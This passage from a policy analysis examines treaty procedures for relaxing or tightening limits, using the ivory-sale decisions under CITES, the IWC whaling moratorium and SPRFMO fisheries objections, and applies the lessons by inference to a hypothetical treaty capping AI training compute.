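The second sale took six years to arrange. The conference set its terms, and the Standing Committee, a smaller group of parties that oversees the treaty between conferences, decided when sellers and buyers had met them. *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?* (Hsiang and Sekar, 2016) lists most of the decisions.

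| Date | Body | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Conference | Botswana may sell 20 tonnes, Namibia 10 and South Africa 30, but not before May 2004 |
| 2005 | Standing Committee | Refuses to approve China as a buyer |
| 2006 | Standing Committee | Approves Japan as a buyer but holds back the sale |
| June 2007 | Standing Committee | Clears the 60-tonne sale; splits six to six on China, which stays excluded |
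| June 2007 | Conference | Adds other registered government stocks, including Zimbabwe's, and a nine-year pause on new proposals |
| July 2008 | Standing Committee | Approves China by nine votes to three, with two abstentions |

The conference's 2007 decision was a compromise between African states. Kenya had wanted a 20-year moratorium and the southern African countries a yearly trade, according to the hunting-advocacy group Conservation Force in *What Really Happened at CITES COP14 In The Hague*. The parties adopted the compromise by consensus. CITES's *Consideration of Proposals for Amendment of Appendices I and II* (2022) quotes the resulting annotation, which set these conditions:

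- The ivory had to come from government stocks registered by 31 January 2007, and could not include seized tusks or tusks of unknown origin.
- Buyers had to have laws and domestic controls that would prevent re-export, which the Secretariat verified.
- Each buying country would receive a single sale under the Secretariat's supervision.
- Sellers had to spend the proceeds only on elephant conservation and on communities in or near elephant range.
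- The Standing Committee could stop the trade if a country broke the rules or if the trade proved harmful to other elephant populations.

In the spring of 2008 the Secretariat audited the stocks and found about 108 tonnes that qualified: 51.1 in South Africa, 43.7 in Botswana, 9.2 in Namibia and 3.8 in Zimbabwe, according to a report from the Tokyo Metropolitan Government. That autumn the four countries auctioned 101,766 kilograms to China and Japan. The auctions raised $15.4 million (AFP, *Ivory auctions raise 15,4-million for elephant conservation*, 2008), or about $150 a kilogram.

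After the conference first approved the relaxation in 2002, the amount of ivory rose from 60 tonnes to 102 and the number of buyers from one to two. The conference approved the extra ivory, but the committee admitted China, whose bid had failed on a tied vote a year earlier. The committee made this decision with nine votes, although it mattered to every country with elephants. It had some basis for changing its mind, since China's enforcement score in the treaty's ivory-seizure database had risen from 6 percent in 2002 to 58 percent in 2007, according to CITES.

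### Requests since 2008

The nine-year pause covered only populations already in Appendix II. Tanzania and Zambia, whose elephants were in Appendix I, asked to sell ivory in 2010, and the parties refused. In 2016, about a year before the pause ended, Namibia and Zimbabwe proposed deleting the annotation on their elephants. The conference considered both proposals despite the pause and soundly defeated them, with Japan in favour and the EU and the United States against, according to Africa Geographic.

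In 2019 the parties rejected new requests to sell ivory and a proposal to return all African elephants to Appendix I. Zimbabwe tried again in 2022, arguing that the four countries had about 256,000 elephants, more than 60 percent of Africa's total, and that the treaty still effectively treated them as an Appendix I population. That proposal also failed.

Namibia's 2025 request also failed. Namibia wanted to sell 46 tonnes of registered ivory, according to the Mail & Guardian, and to delete the whole annotation on its elephants. Its elephant population had grown from about 7,500 in 1995 to more than 25,600 in 2023, as Smit reports in *CITES votes no to Namibia’s ivory, rhino horn trade proposal*. Parties voted 81 to 22 against the proposal, with 14 abstentions. Even if every abstaining party had voted yes, it would have had 36 of 117 votes.

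At the same conference, Kazakhstan won permission to reopen trade in the saiga, an antelope, by 111 votes to 7. The country's herd had recovered from 21,000 animals in 2003 to nearly 4 million, and Kazakhstan had negotiated extra safeguards with the United States, the EU and Britain. Namibia's proposal to sell rhino horn lost by 31 votes to 70 even though it named verified buyers and a limit of 200 kilograms a year, so safeguards alone were not enough. Earth Negotiations Bulletin attributes part of the resistance to memories of the 2008 ivory sale, which some parties blame for a rise in poaching.

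### Did the 2008 sale increase poaching?

Supporters of the sale expected legal ivory to meet some of the demand and so reduce poaching. Hsiang and Sekar argue that two other effects could outweigh this one. Legal supply makes smuggling easier because illegal ivory can pass as legal, and it can attract new buyers by making ivory respectable again. Theory does not determine which effect is largest, so they examined the monitoring data.

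Field staff at sites across Africa and Asia count dead elephants and record how many were killed illegally. The programme's index, PIKE, is the number of illegally killed elephants found divided by the total number of carcasses found. The ratio cancels out differences in elephant numbers and search effort, provided staff are equally likely to find either kind of carcass.

Hsiang and Sekar compared each site with its own past, using 562 yearly observations from 77 sites between 2003 and 2013. They estimated that PIKE jumped by 0.13 in 2008, with a standard error of 0.05, from an average of 0.34 before the sale. They converted this into a change in poaching with the formula

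illegal carcasses = other carcasses × PIKE ÷ (1 − PIKE).

A PIKE of 0.34 and 13.57 other carcasses per site in 2007 imply 6.99 illegally killed elephants per site. In 2008, a PIKE of 0.47 and 13.09 other carcasses per site imply 11.61, or 66 percent more.

The estimate stayed between about 0.12 and 0.16 under different assumptions about the underlying trend. When the analysis covered only the two or three years on either side of the sale, the jump was similar in size but no longer statistically significant. Seizures of ivory leaving African countries also rose, from 4.8 to 8.4 per country per year, according to NBER's *Did a Legal Ivory Sale Increase Smuggling and Poaching?* (2016).

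The MIKE and ETIS Technical Advisory Group (2016), the expert panel that advises CITES on the data, rejected the study. It argued that poaching had been climbing steadily since 2006, before the parties approved the sale, and that the apparent jump came from ignoring how many carcasses each site reported. At a site with three carcasses, a single poached elephant can raise the poached share from 0 to 0.33. The group also named other possible causes, such as the financial crisis, cheaper shipping and the pause on further sales.

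On the World Bank's blog, the economists Quy-Toan Do, Andrei Levchenko and Lin Ma also reanalysed the data. They found the jump only at small sites, and noted that seven large sites accounted for about half of the illegally killed elephants. They also found that the sale had no discernible effect on ivory prices. This doesn't rule out a rise in poaching, because easier smuggling lowers prices while new demand raises them, and the two effects could cancel out.

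Hsiang and Sekar (2016) replied in *Evidence Should Be Used in Global Management of Endangered Species* that the advisory group's method, correctly applied, gave nearly the same result. They found a jump of 0.128 when they weighted each site by its average number of carcasses. They also pointed out that shipping costs fell in 2009, a year too late to explain the jump, that the parties had agreed the pause in 2007, and that Chinese sales of gold and jewellery showed no similar jump. According to the World Bank's *Weekly links September 30*, they attributed the other reanalysis's findings to statistical and coding errors and maintained that their own result held at large sites.

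Part of this dispute is about whether to give equal weight to each site or to each carcass. Weighting sites equally shows what happened at a typical site, while weighting carcasses equally makes the result depend mostly on a few large parks. Neither method is wrong, but a finding that changes with the method is less certain.

The timing is also a problem for Hsiang and Sekar. The committee approved China in July 2008, but the ivory did not reach Asia until 2009, so it could not have hidden smuggled tusks in 2008. If poachers reacted only from July, and staff found carcasses evenly through the year, PIKE would have had to rise by about 0.26 in the second half of 2008 to lift the yearly figure by 0.13. That is well above the average rise of 0.16 from 2008 to 2013. Poachers may have reacted earlier, since officials visited China in March and reported no irregularities. Monthly data could show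 whether they did, but CITES did not release them to Hsiang and Sekar because of its agreements with the countries that collect them.

The evidence therefore does not settle whether the sale caused a jump, but it counts against the prediction that legal ivory would reduce poaching. Even the advisory group's figures rise until 2011, apart from a dip in 2009. Hsiang and Sekar attribute that dip largely to a drought that killed many elephants at two Kenyan sites, which lowered the share killed illegally.

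### What a reservation could do once trade reopened

A party with a reservation counts as a non-party for trade in that species until it withdraws the reservation. Article XXIII also lets a state enter reservations on particular species when it joins. Like other opt-outs, a reservation is of little use to a state that opposes a relaxation.

If Kenya had entered a reservation against the 1997 decision on Botswana's elephants, the decision would still have applied to Botswana and Japan, and Kenya would have had fewer treaty duties. An importing state that wants to keep ivory out can more simply ban imports under its own law, as Article XIV allows every party to do.

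An exporting state might instead use a reservation to escape the conditions of a sale. If Namibia had done this in 2007 and offered its tusks to any buyer, other parties would still have had to treat ivory sold outside the conditions as Appendix I ivory and refuse commercial imports. Namibia would have needed a buyer that was outside the treaty or had a reservation of its own. An importing state with a reservation would similarly have needed a seller free of the conditions. (These are inferences from the convention's text.)

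Resolution Conf. 9.24 also discourages reservations. A party with a reservation on an Appendix I species cannot propose moving that species to Appendix II with an export quota unless it agrees to withdraw the reservation within 90 days after the change is adopted.

A training limit would lack this protection, because a state can train a model without a trading partner (also an inference).

### A single permitted training run

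A one-off ivory sale, like a Montreal exemption, is a possible model for permitting a single training run above the cap, such as one at 10^25 FLOP. The ivory case suggests several further problems with such a permit, though all of these are inferences.

The Standing Committee's power to stop harmful trade was of little use in a one-off sale, because the auctions were over within weeks and Hsiang and Sekar published their estimate almost eight years later. A training run could be over just as quickly, so the treaty body would need to check safeguards before the run began and at set points during it, such as 3 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The run would have to stop at each point until the body approved the next stage.

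A permit can also help hide activity it does not allow. Hsiang and Sekar cite a report that Chinese dealers sold legal carvings but kept the identity cards and used them to pass off smuggled ivory as legal. A developer could similarly use a permit for one large training run to hide a second if inspectors checked only that the data centre had a permit. Tying the permit to particular chips and accounting for all their computing time would make this harder.

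The parties should decide in advance how they will judge the result. CITES collected baseline data before the 2008 sale, but its experts and outside economists still disagreed about how to analyse them. A single worldwide event has no comparison group, so the conclusion depends heavily on the method. Parties to a training treaty could agree beforehand on what to measure, such as dangerous capabilities in the finished model or attempts by others to exceed the cap, and on what result would rule out another permit.

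The parties should also expect more applications. The first ivory sale led to a larger one, and sellers have kept asking since. A pause after the first training run would give the parties time to study it, but the pause would need to cover every state, including those that had not yet had a permit. Those states would have the most reason to object, since the first developer would keep its model throughout the pause.

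## A temporary halt that needs a three-quarters vote to end: commercial whaling

CITES parties have reopened the ivory trade twice, but the members of the International Whaling Commission (IWC) have not reopened commercial whaling since voting in 1982 to set its catch limits to zero. They agreed then to review the halt by 1990. Ending it takes three quarters of the votes, as starting it did, and no proposal to end it has come close. The case is good evidence of how a temporary restriction can become lasting. It offers no evidence of how states would have behaved after a restart, because every attempt to relax the halt failed.

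### How the catch limits became zero

The whaling convention of 1946 keeps its catch limits in an annex called the Schedule. The official English text, in Overheid.nl's *Verdrag tot regeling van de walvisvangst* (1946), sets out how members change it:

1. Three quarters of the members voting must support the change.
2. The Commission notifies all member governments. If none objects within 90 days, the change takes effect for everyone.
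3. If any government objects, the change is on hold for everyone for another 90 days. Other governments can object during that time, or within 30 days of the last objection received in it, if that is later.
4. The change then takes effect for every member that has not objected. An objector stays outside it until it withdraws the objection.

The second period lets a whaling state see whether its competitors will opt out of a limit before deciding whether to accept it.

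Before the halt, the catch limit for each stock depended on its maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch that the stock can replace year after year. The International Whaling Commission's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946 Schedule* (2019) still contains the formula. Whalers could take up to 90 percent of the yield from a stock at the size that produces it. The limit fell by a tenth of its full value for every 1 percent that the stock was below that size. If the yield was 1,000 whales, the limit was 900 for a stock at that size, 630 for one 3 percent below it, and zero for one 10 percent below.

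A small error in estimating a stock could therefore decide whether anyone was allowed to hunt it. The International Whaling Commission's history of the halt, *The 'moratorium'*, gives scientific uncertainty as one reason for the 1982 decision. Another was that members disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all.

The vote was 25 to 7 with 5 abstentions, as Caron (1995) records in *The International Whaling Commission and the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission*. Abstentions did not count toward the three-quarters threshold, since 25 of 37 is only 68 percent. If two of the abstaining states had voted against, the halt would have failed 25 to 9, with 74 percent in favor.

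The new paragraph 10(e) of the Schedule set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season at sea and the 1986 coastal season, "and thereafter". It also committed the Commission to assess the halt's effects on whale stocks by 1990 and to "consider modification of this provision and the establishment of other catch limits". It did not specify what would happen if members failed to agree on other limits, so the zero limits continued. Under a sunset clause, the halt would have ended unless members renewed it.

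### The review that changed no limit

The Commission's Scientific Committee first reviewed the size, recent trend and productivity of whale stocks. It then worked for more than eight years on the Revised Management Procedure, a method of setting safe catch limits that allows for how poor the data on whales will probably remain.

The Commission was slow to act on this work. In 1993 the committee's chair, Hammond, resigned. Caron quotes him as calling it unacceptable for a body with a mandate to manage whaling "not to have a workable procedure on its books".

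Members of the International Whaling Commission accepted the procedure in *Resolution 1994-5* (1994) but did not put it into use. They first wanted a wider Revised Management Scheme, including inspectors and observers to detect under-reported or misreported catches. Japan asked for a small exception, an interim allocation of 50 minke whales for coastal communities, but lost by 9 votes to 14, according to a Commission press release.

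Inspection was a reasonable condition, because a catch limit does little if whalers can lie about their catch. But the talks on it kept widening, and by 2001 members were also arguing about satellite-style tracking of vessels, a DNA register of every whale killed, checks on meat in shops, and who would pay.

In 2004 the Commission's chair proposed a package to settle these disputes. Under it, paragraph 10(e) would lapse on a fixed date, and for an initial period, such as five years, whalers could hunt only in waters under national jurisdiction. Some governments found the controls too weak. Others objected to any link between adopting the scheme and lifting the halt, so commercial whaling might not have resumed even with a finished inspection system.

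Japan put its own version of the scheme to a vote in 2005. It needed 39 of the 52 votes cast but received 23, with 29 against and 5 abstentions. In 2006 the working group reported an impasse, and the Commission planned no further formal work on the scheme. Members began talks on the organisation's future the following year, according to the International Whaling Commission's *Chronological Overview*, but they have set no commercial limit above zero since.

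The Schedule now has a different default for Indigenous communities' subsistence hunts, which the halt does not cover. From 2026, their limits continue for six years at a time if the scientists advise that this will not harm the stock, no country that depends on the hunt asks for a change, and the hunting country has reported on time that its hunt is unchanged. Members first used this procedure in 2024, according to NOAA's *U.S. sees progress at International Whaling Commission meeting*. Commercial limits, by contrast, stay at zero until three quarters of the voters agree on another number, however favourable the scientific advice.

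### How few members can keep the halt in place

Caron traces the problem to the 1982 wording, which required members to reassess the halt after some years but not to approve it again. The three-quarters rule had protected whaling states from new restrictions, but once the halt was in force, the same rule made it harder to end.

A proposal to end the halt needs at least three votes in favour for every vote against. The Commission has 89 members, so if all of them voted, 23 could keep the halt against the wishes of the other 66. Attendance is often lower, and if 65 voted, 17 would be enough.

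The EU's member states can keep the halt in place on their own. Twenty-four of them belong to the International Whaling Commission, and the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be adopted* (2026) would have them vote as a bloc to keep the halt at the 2026, 2028 and 2030 meetings. Ending it against their 24 votes would take 72 votes in favour, but there are only 65 other members.

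Supporters of whaling won a simple majority in 2006, when they passed a declaration calling the halt "no longer necessary" by 33 votes to 32, according to Scoop's *Japan seize majority at whaling commission*. A declaration can't change the Schedule, and an amendment would have needed 49 votes with the same turnout.

They have since lost that majority. In 2024 members voted 37 to 12 for an EU-proposed resolution backing the halt, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*. Norway voted against and Iceland abstained.

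The latest attempt came at the meeting in Hobart, Australia, from 27 September to 2 October 2026. Antigua and Barbuda and four co-sponsors proposed a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales that would have opened a path towards commercial hunting. Grenada withdrew it on the last day, according to Mongabay's *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026). Even if adopted, the resolution would not have ended the halt, because ending it requires an amendment.

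The three-quarters rule also blocks further tightening. A proposed South Atlantic whale sanctuary failed by one vote in 2024, according to Presseportal's *IWC meeting strengthens whaling moratorium* (2024), and again in Hobart, according to taz's *„Bittere Bilanz“ für Meeressäuger* (2026).

### Objecting, leaving and coming back

Seven states voted against the halt, and four of them lodged objections in time.

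| State | Objection to the halt | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Lodged and never withdrawn | Resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and is still a member |
| Soviet Union, now Russia | Lodged and never withdrawn | Not bound, but has not hunted commercially in recent years |
| Japan | Lodged, then withdrawn in stages in 1987 and 1988 | Hunted under research permits, left in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling |
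| Peru | Lodged, then withdrawn in July 1983 | Bound by the halt |
| Iceland | None | Left in 1992, returned in 2002 with a reservation and resumed in 2006 |
| Brazil and South Korea | None | Bound by the halt |

Norway has the most secure position. It also objected when the Commission classified the minke whales it hunts as a protected stock, a classification that would have banned hunting them commercially even without paragraph 10(e). Norway sets its own quota and keeps its vote in the Commission. Its quota for 2026 is 1,641 minke whales, according to Tridge's *Norway Reopens Annual Whale Hunt Despite Pressure to End Commercial Whaling* (2026).

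An objection protected a country legally but left it open to political pressure. US law at the time required the government to cut a country's fishing allocation in American waters by at least half if it found that the country was undermining the Commission's work. The government could also ban imports of the country's fish. Caron notes that in 1979 the threat of such measures led Spain to observe a whale quota it had objected to. The same laws probably help explain why Japan gave up an objection it was entitled to keep.

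Japan could not reverse that decision, because the period for objecting had ended years before. It then used Article VIII of the convention, which lets a government issue its own permits to kill whales for research, and killed hundreds in the Antarctic and North Pacific, according to AFP. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify as research. Since leaving the Commission in 2019, Japan has hunted whales commercially in its own waters, but it can no longer vote on whether to lift the halt.

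Iceland had used the objection procedure before, against a ban on a type of harpoon, but it let the deadline for objecting to the halt pass. Ten years after leaving, it rejoined with a reservation to paragraph 10(e). It promised not to allow commercial whaling before 2006, or after that while talks on the management scheme were making progress. The talks reached an impasse in 2006, and Iceland resumed commercial whaling that year. Eighteen members, including the United States, Britain and Australia, objected to the reservation, so Iceland's exemption is more open to dispute than Norway's.

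That exemption may soon matter less. Iceland's government plans to submit a bill in February 2027 that could ban whaling permanently, according to AsiaOne's *Iceland to consider whaling ban, potentially leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (2026). Iceland's 2026 quota was 150 fin whales, and its whalers had caught 80 by 9 September.

A member that accepted the halt in 1983 as a short pause cannot object to it four decades later, because objections apply only to amendments and keeping the limits at zero doesn't require one. After the 2014 meeting, the notice to governments recorded that "no modifications were made" to the zero limits (International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* (2014)), so members got no new chance to opt out. The objection procedure therefore helped only the states that objected at the start and did not withdraw their objections.

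### Protection or a broken promise

Supporters of the halt argue that it prevented a premature restart. *IWC70*, a statement by the conservation group OceanCare, cites the recovery of some whale populations as proof that the halt worked. The recovery shows that stopping large-scale hunting helped, but not that the limits had to stay at zero, because the Revised Management Procedure would have allowed only small catches, and in 2004 scientists could give advice under it for very few stocks.

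The better argument for requiring a three-quarters vote is that a small catch limit would have been hard to enforce. Without agreed inspection, nobody could have been sure that whalers were keeping to it, and a depleted whale population takes decades to recover.

Whaling states reply that the Commission changed the terms. They say they accepted a pause while scientists worked out safe limits, and that the scientists did so. In 2000 Japan's delegation accused the United States, Britain and New Zealand of deliberately delaying the inspection scheme, according to *IWC stands by whaling ban* (The Japan Times, 2000). The convention requires amendments to be based on scientific findings and to take the whaling industry's interests into account.

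Some opposition to commercial whaling would have remained however many whales there were. The UK Government has maintained that there is no humane way to kill a whale at sea. But it also helped draft minimum conditions for killing methods, so its position does not prove that it negotiated in bad faith.

In paragraph 10(e), the Commission explicitly promised only an assessment and a discussion of other limits, and it carried out both, although late. But the Commission acknowledges in its own history that the wording implied that limits above zero might become possible for some stocks as knowledge improved. States that relied on that implication could fairly complain, even if they had no legal claim.

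The stalemate also harmed conservation. Canada left the IWC soon after the 1982 vote, and Iceland and Japan left later. Norway, Iceland and Japan now set their own limits, and the European Commission notes that the IWC has not set or endorsed any of them under its more cautious procedure. Approving a small catch might have kept these hunts under international supervision, although whaling states might have rejected limits they found too low. The halt has stopped commercial whaling almost everywhere, but the IWC has little control over the whaling that continues.

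A halt on AI training could follow the same course, though this is an inference. If 40 states banned training runs above 10^24 FLOP, promised a review after five years, and required three quarters of the votes to change the limit, eleven of them could keep the ban indefinitely, whatever the review found. Cautious states might want that. But if the parties intend the halt to end once certain safeguards exist, the treaty would need to name those safeguards, say who judges whether developers have met them, and state what happens to the limit if the parties cannot agree.

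The whaling case also suggests that a state would have good reason to object to a training halt at the start if it doubted the halt would ever end. This would be true even if it planned to comply for the time being, because it could not object later. Norway could resume whaling in 1993 because it had never withdrawn its objection. In a training treaty, a few such objections from states with large AI developers could make the halt ineffective.

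## What opting out can and cannot do when a limit is loosened

Norway's objection to the whaling halt gave it what it wanted, because it wanted to keep hunting. An objection would do much less for a state that opposed lifting the halt, since such a state wants other countries to stop. Ivory reservations have the same weakness for a country that opposes a sale. The argument behind both cases has four premises:

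1. An opt-out changes only the obligations of the state that makes it.
2. When parties tighten a rule, they give up some freedom. A state that opts out keeps its freedom.
3. When parties loosen a rule, they gain freedom. A state that opts out keeps only its own restraint, while the others may now do what it fears.
4. The harm it fears crosses borders, so it can suffer from what the others do.

If all four are true, opting out of a looser limit gives a state no protection. A state that wants to restrain itself doesn't need to opt out either, because the higher limit permits larger training runs without requiring them. It could accept the higher limit, keep its own runs within the old one, and remain free to change its mind.

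States in the shipping, health and whaling cases used or considered opt-outs against new restrictions. Few opt-outs from looser rules are on record, so the points below about AI training are inferences, mostly from treaty texts.

### Three states and a higher limit

Suppose A, B and C are the only parties to a training treaty, and A and B want to raise its limit from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP. Each state that uses the new limit does one training run at 10^25. Assume each of these large runs has an independent 1 percent chance of causing an accident that harms all three states, and that smaller runs carry no such risk. With k large runs, the risk to every state is 1 − 0.99^k.

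| Situation | Large runs | Risk to each state | Who gains an advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limit stays at 10^24 | 0 | 0% | Nobody |
| The limit rises and all three use it | 3 | 2.97% | Nobody |
| The limit rises and C opts out | 2 | 1.99% | A and B over C |
| The limit later returns to 10^24 and A opts out | 1 | 1.00% | A over B and C |

By opting out of the increase, C lowers its risk from 2.97 to 1.99 percent. A and B get the same reduction, along with models that C lacks. Only a vote or a veto against the change could have kept the limit where it was, as C wanted. In a larger treaty, a single opt-out reduces the risk by even less. With 20 states, it lowers the risk from 18.2 to 17.4 percent.

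The result would be different if C had most of the computing power. If A and B could each do one large run and C could do ten, C's restraint would cut the risk from 11.4 to 1.99 percent. But C could achieve this without an opt-out, by not using the higher limit.

C might also train at 10^25 itself, even though it would have preferred that nobody did, if falling behind A and B would be worse for it than an extra percentage point of risk. So a lack of opt-outs would be poor evidence that states supported the higher limit.

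### Where the argument can fail

Some harms stay mostly local. If C's main worry is the electricity and water that very large data centres use, it can largely protect itself by keeping the lower limit on its own territory. But the harms that would lead states to halt training can cross borders. A model that escaped its developer's control, or that helped people attack computer networks, could harm C no matter where A had trained it.

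C would also have some protection if it could withhold chips from A and B, but it would have that power whether or not it opted out. An opt-out might still help if the treaty required parties to supply chips for permitted uses, since C could argue that it owed no such duty for runs above the old limit. The power would fade with time, because chips C had already delivered would keep working and its refusal would give A and B a reason to find other suppliers.

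The premise most open to legal challenge is that an opt-out changes only C's own obligations. Under the default rules on amendment, A and B may still owe it to C to keep to the old limit, so C's refusal could work as a veto. Opting out of a relaxation would then have more effect than opting out of a tightening.

A treaty's opt-out clause can settle whether a state that opts out may still hold others to the old limit. CITES treats a state with a reservation as a non-party for trade in the species concerned, which leaves it little basis for holding others to the old rule. A training treaty could provide that no party may enforce the old limit once the new one is in force. Or it could provide that every party still owes compliance with the old limit to any state that opts out, which would in effect give each state a veto. If the text only exempted objectors from the change, A and C would probably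 disagree about what A still owed, and A might finish its run before anyone resolved the dispute.

### Why two parties cannot easily make their own deal

Many treaty duties can be split into separate duties between pairs of countries. If countries A, B and C let one another's airlines land, A can end the arrangement with B and keep it with C. By contrast, a training limit is an *interdependent obligation*, a duty that each party performs only because all the others do. Article 60(2)(c) of the United Nations convention on the law of treaties covers treaties under which a serious breach by one party "radically changes the position of every party", though the convention does not use the term "interdependent obligation".

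Two articles restrict what A and B can agree without C. Article 41, on lasting changes between some of the parties, would probably rule out a private move to 10^25, for the reasons that apply to disarmament treaties. Article 58 covers temporary suspensions. Suppose that A and B agree to suspend the limit between themselves for six months so that each can carry out one large run. If the treaty does not provide for such suspensions, the deal is lawful only if:

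- the treaty does not prohibit it
- it does not affect the other parties' enjoyment of their rights or the performance of their obligations
- it is compatible with the treaty's object and purpose.

A and B would have to notify C but would not need its consent. Their deal would probably still be unlawful, because C's main right under the treaty is that A and B stay below the limit.

Side agreements are easier to defend when an activity has a sender and a receiver. The London Protocol, a treaty on dumping at sea, banned countries from exporting carbon dioxide for burial under the seabed. The parties adopted an amendment in 2009 to allow it, but ratification was slow, and the working paper *Carbon Capture and Storage and the London Protocol* set out ways around the delay. Garrett (2010), in slides for the International Energy Agency, preferred applying the amendment provisionally. If the parties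 could not agree on that, the fallbacks included modifying or suspending the export ban between the states concerned. The exporting and importing countries can agree to this between themselves, although a leak could still affect others. An AI training run has no importing country, so there is no second state whose consent would complete such an agreement.

If A trains at 10^25, C's remedies depend on whether A has breached the treaty. If a valid relaxation has ended the old limit for everyone, A has not breached it and Article 60 does not apply. If A still owes C the old limit, the run is probably a material breach, and C may suspend the treaty with respect to itself. C must first give at least three months' notice, except in cases of special urgency.

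But suspension would only free C to train above 10^24 as well. That helps a state that wants to keep up with A, and the threat of it might deter A if C had a large AI industry. It doesn't help a cautious state with few chips. The other parties could act together to suspend or terminate the treaty in their relations with A, but this requires unanimity, so B, which has a large run of its own, could block it.

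C could also argue under Article 62 that releasing the others from the limit was a fundamental change of circumstances. This article covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, so the argument would be weak if the treaty had a procedure for raising the limit. Even if C won, it would gain only the right to leave the treaty or suspend it.

### Opting out of a return to the lower limit

Suppose the first runs at 10^25 alarm the parties and they vote to go back to 10^24. An opt-out gives A what it wants, since it can keep training at 10^25 while B and C stop. In the example, the risk falls to 1 percent, but now only A has the advantage. B may have been willing to return to the old limit if everyone did, but now has a reason to opt out too. If it does, C is the only state bound by the lower limit.

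A few refusals can therefore defeat a tightening that most states support. If ten states each had an independent 90 percent chance of accepting the lower limit, the chance that all ten would accept would be 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. Real decisions would not be independent, because an opt-out by a leading developer state would probably lead others to opt out too. The whaling convention's extra objection period exists partly to let states respond to each other's objections in this way.

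Reciprocity is a weak defence against this. Under Article 21 of the United Nations convention, a reservation also releases the other party to the same extent in its dealings with the reserving state. If a training treaty applied this rule to opt-outs, B would no longer owe A compliance with the 10^24 limit, but it would still owe compliance to C, so it could not exceed the limit.

If a treaty lets states opt out of both increases and decreases in a limit, it is easier to loosen than to tighten again, because states that want the higher limit can use it and then opt out of a return to the lower one. Drafters could prevent this by allowing no opt-outs from a return to an earlier limit. Under a related rule in Article 20(2) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a reservation to a treaty among a few states needs every other party's acceptance if applying the whole treaty among all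 parties is an essential condition of each one's consent.

A ban on opt-outs might lead states to refuse to join, vote against every tightening, or withdraw. But a state usually loses more by withdrawing than by opting out. A state that left a training treaty would lose its vote and any right to see the results of inspections in its rivals' data centres, whereas a state that opted out could keep both. If opting out were banned, the prospect of losing both might persuade some reluctant states to accept the lower limit.

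### An objection with conditions: the South Pacific fisheries

A treaty can also allow opt-outs but attach conditions to them. The South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation (SPRFMO) has managed fishing on the high seas of the South Pacific since its convention entered into force in 2012. In a letter during the negotiations, the EC (European Community) suggested three voting systems: consensus, majority voting with a right to object, or a mixture of the two. The final convention mixes them and restricts the right to object:

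1. The organisation's Commission, made up of its members, seeks consensus. If that fails, it can decide by three quarters of the votes cast for or against.
2. The decision becomes binding 90 days after members receive notice of it. A member has 60 days from the notice to object.
3. The objector must show either that the decision unjustifiably discriminates against it, or that it conflicts with the convention or the international law of the sea.
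4. The objector must also adopt alternative measures that are equivalent in effect and start on the same date.
5. A review panel forms within 30 days of the objection deadline and reports within another 45. In a case with one objector it has three members. The objector and the Commission's chair choose one each and agree on the third.
6. If the panel rejects both the objection and the alternative measures, the objector has 45 days to comply or begin dispute settlement.

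The objector pays 70 percent of the panel's costs unless the panel decides otherwise. Members appear to have lodged only four objections: the three listed in SPRFMO's *Article 17* and one that China later withdrew. The conditions may have discouraged other objections, but members can also settle complaints by transferring catch quotas, so the low number does not prove that the conditions work.

Russia lodged the first objection in 2013, after the Commission limited catches of Chilean jack mackerel, a badly depleted fish, to 360,000 tonnes. The Commission based members' shares on their 2010 catches. Russia had reported 41,315 tonnes for that year from a single ship, the *Lafayette*, according to the SPRFMO Review Panel's *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (2013). But French inspectors had found no fishing gear on board, and Peru had recorded its vessels transferring 31,275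 tonnes to the ship. The Commission disregarded the Russian figure, which left Russia with no share.

Russia responded by setting itself a limit of 19,944 tonnes. The panel agreed that giving Russia a zero share was unjustifiable discrimination, since Russia had a long history in the fishery. It did not accept Russia's own limit as equivalent, because those tonnes could come out of other members' shares. It recommended that Russia catch only what the other members left, starting after data showed that the total catch was unlikely to reach 360,000 tonnes and stopping if it did.

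Ecuador objected in 2018 after the Commission had loosened the rule by raising the limit for the high seas and Chile's waters about 17 percent, from 443,000 tonnes to 517,582. Ecuador wanted its own share to rise from 0.2391 to 1.13 percent, and proposed to take the extra fish from a "reserve" of 58,418 tonnes. It did not complain that the new limit was too high.

In its *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (2018), the SPRFMO Review Panel rejected Ecuador's case on every point. Ecuador had been absent when members agreed the percentages in 2017, and it had made its requests late. The panel also found that the reserve was for catches in Peru's and Ecuador's own waters. Moving it to the high seas could have increased the total catch, so Ecuador's alternative was not equivalent. Ecuador did better through negotiation. In 2020 the Commission agreed on a percentage for it across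 the whole stock without affecting the other members' percentages.

The third case also followed a relaxation. In 2023 the Commission voted 13 to 3 to raise the limit by 20 percent, but reduced Russia's percentage to make room for Chile and three new entrants. Russia and China both objected, and China withdrew its objection about six weeks later. *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (SPRFMO Review Panel, 2023) criticised the process, in which members had negotiated for five days over percentages meant to last ten years. The panel found procedural discrimination and recommended that Russia's catch rise by 15 percent instead of the 20 percent it had claimed. Russia remained bound by the limit on the total catch.

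In all three cases the objector wanted more fish for itself. A member that thought a higher limit was unsafe could instead argue that the increase conflicted with the convention's conservation duties. If the panel agreed, the Commission would have to meet within 45 days to reconsider the decision. The Commission could then withdraw the increase for everyone, which would protect a cautious state in a way that an ordinary opt-out cannot, but it could also confirm the increase. The higher limit would take effect on day 90, while the panel might not report until day 135, so a training treaty that borrowed this procedure should keep the old limit in force until the panel had reported and any new meeting had ended.

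The same conditions would be harder to apply to a state that objected to a lower training limit. The fisheries panels could compare an objector's tonnage with a fixed total, but a limit on each training run has no such total. Experts could easily disagree about whether a run at 5 × 10^24 FLOP with extra safeguards was as safe as one at 10^24. The South Pacific rules also leave an objector outside a decision while it pursues dispute settlement. In a training treaty, this could give a developer time to finish a run. Drafters could prevent this by making the lower limit apply to the objector until the case ended.

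## Amendments that need ratification: the Basel Ban and other delays

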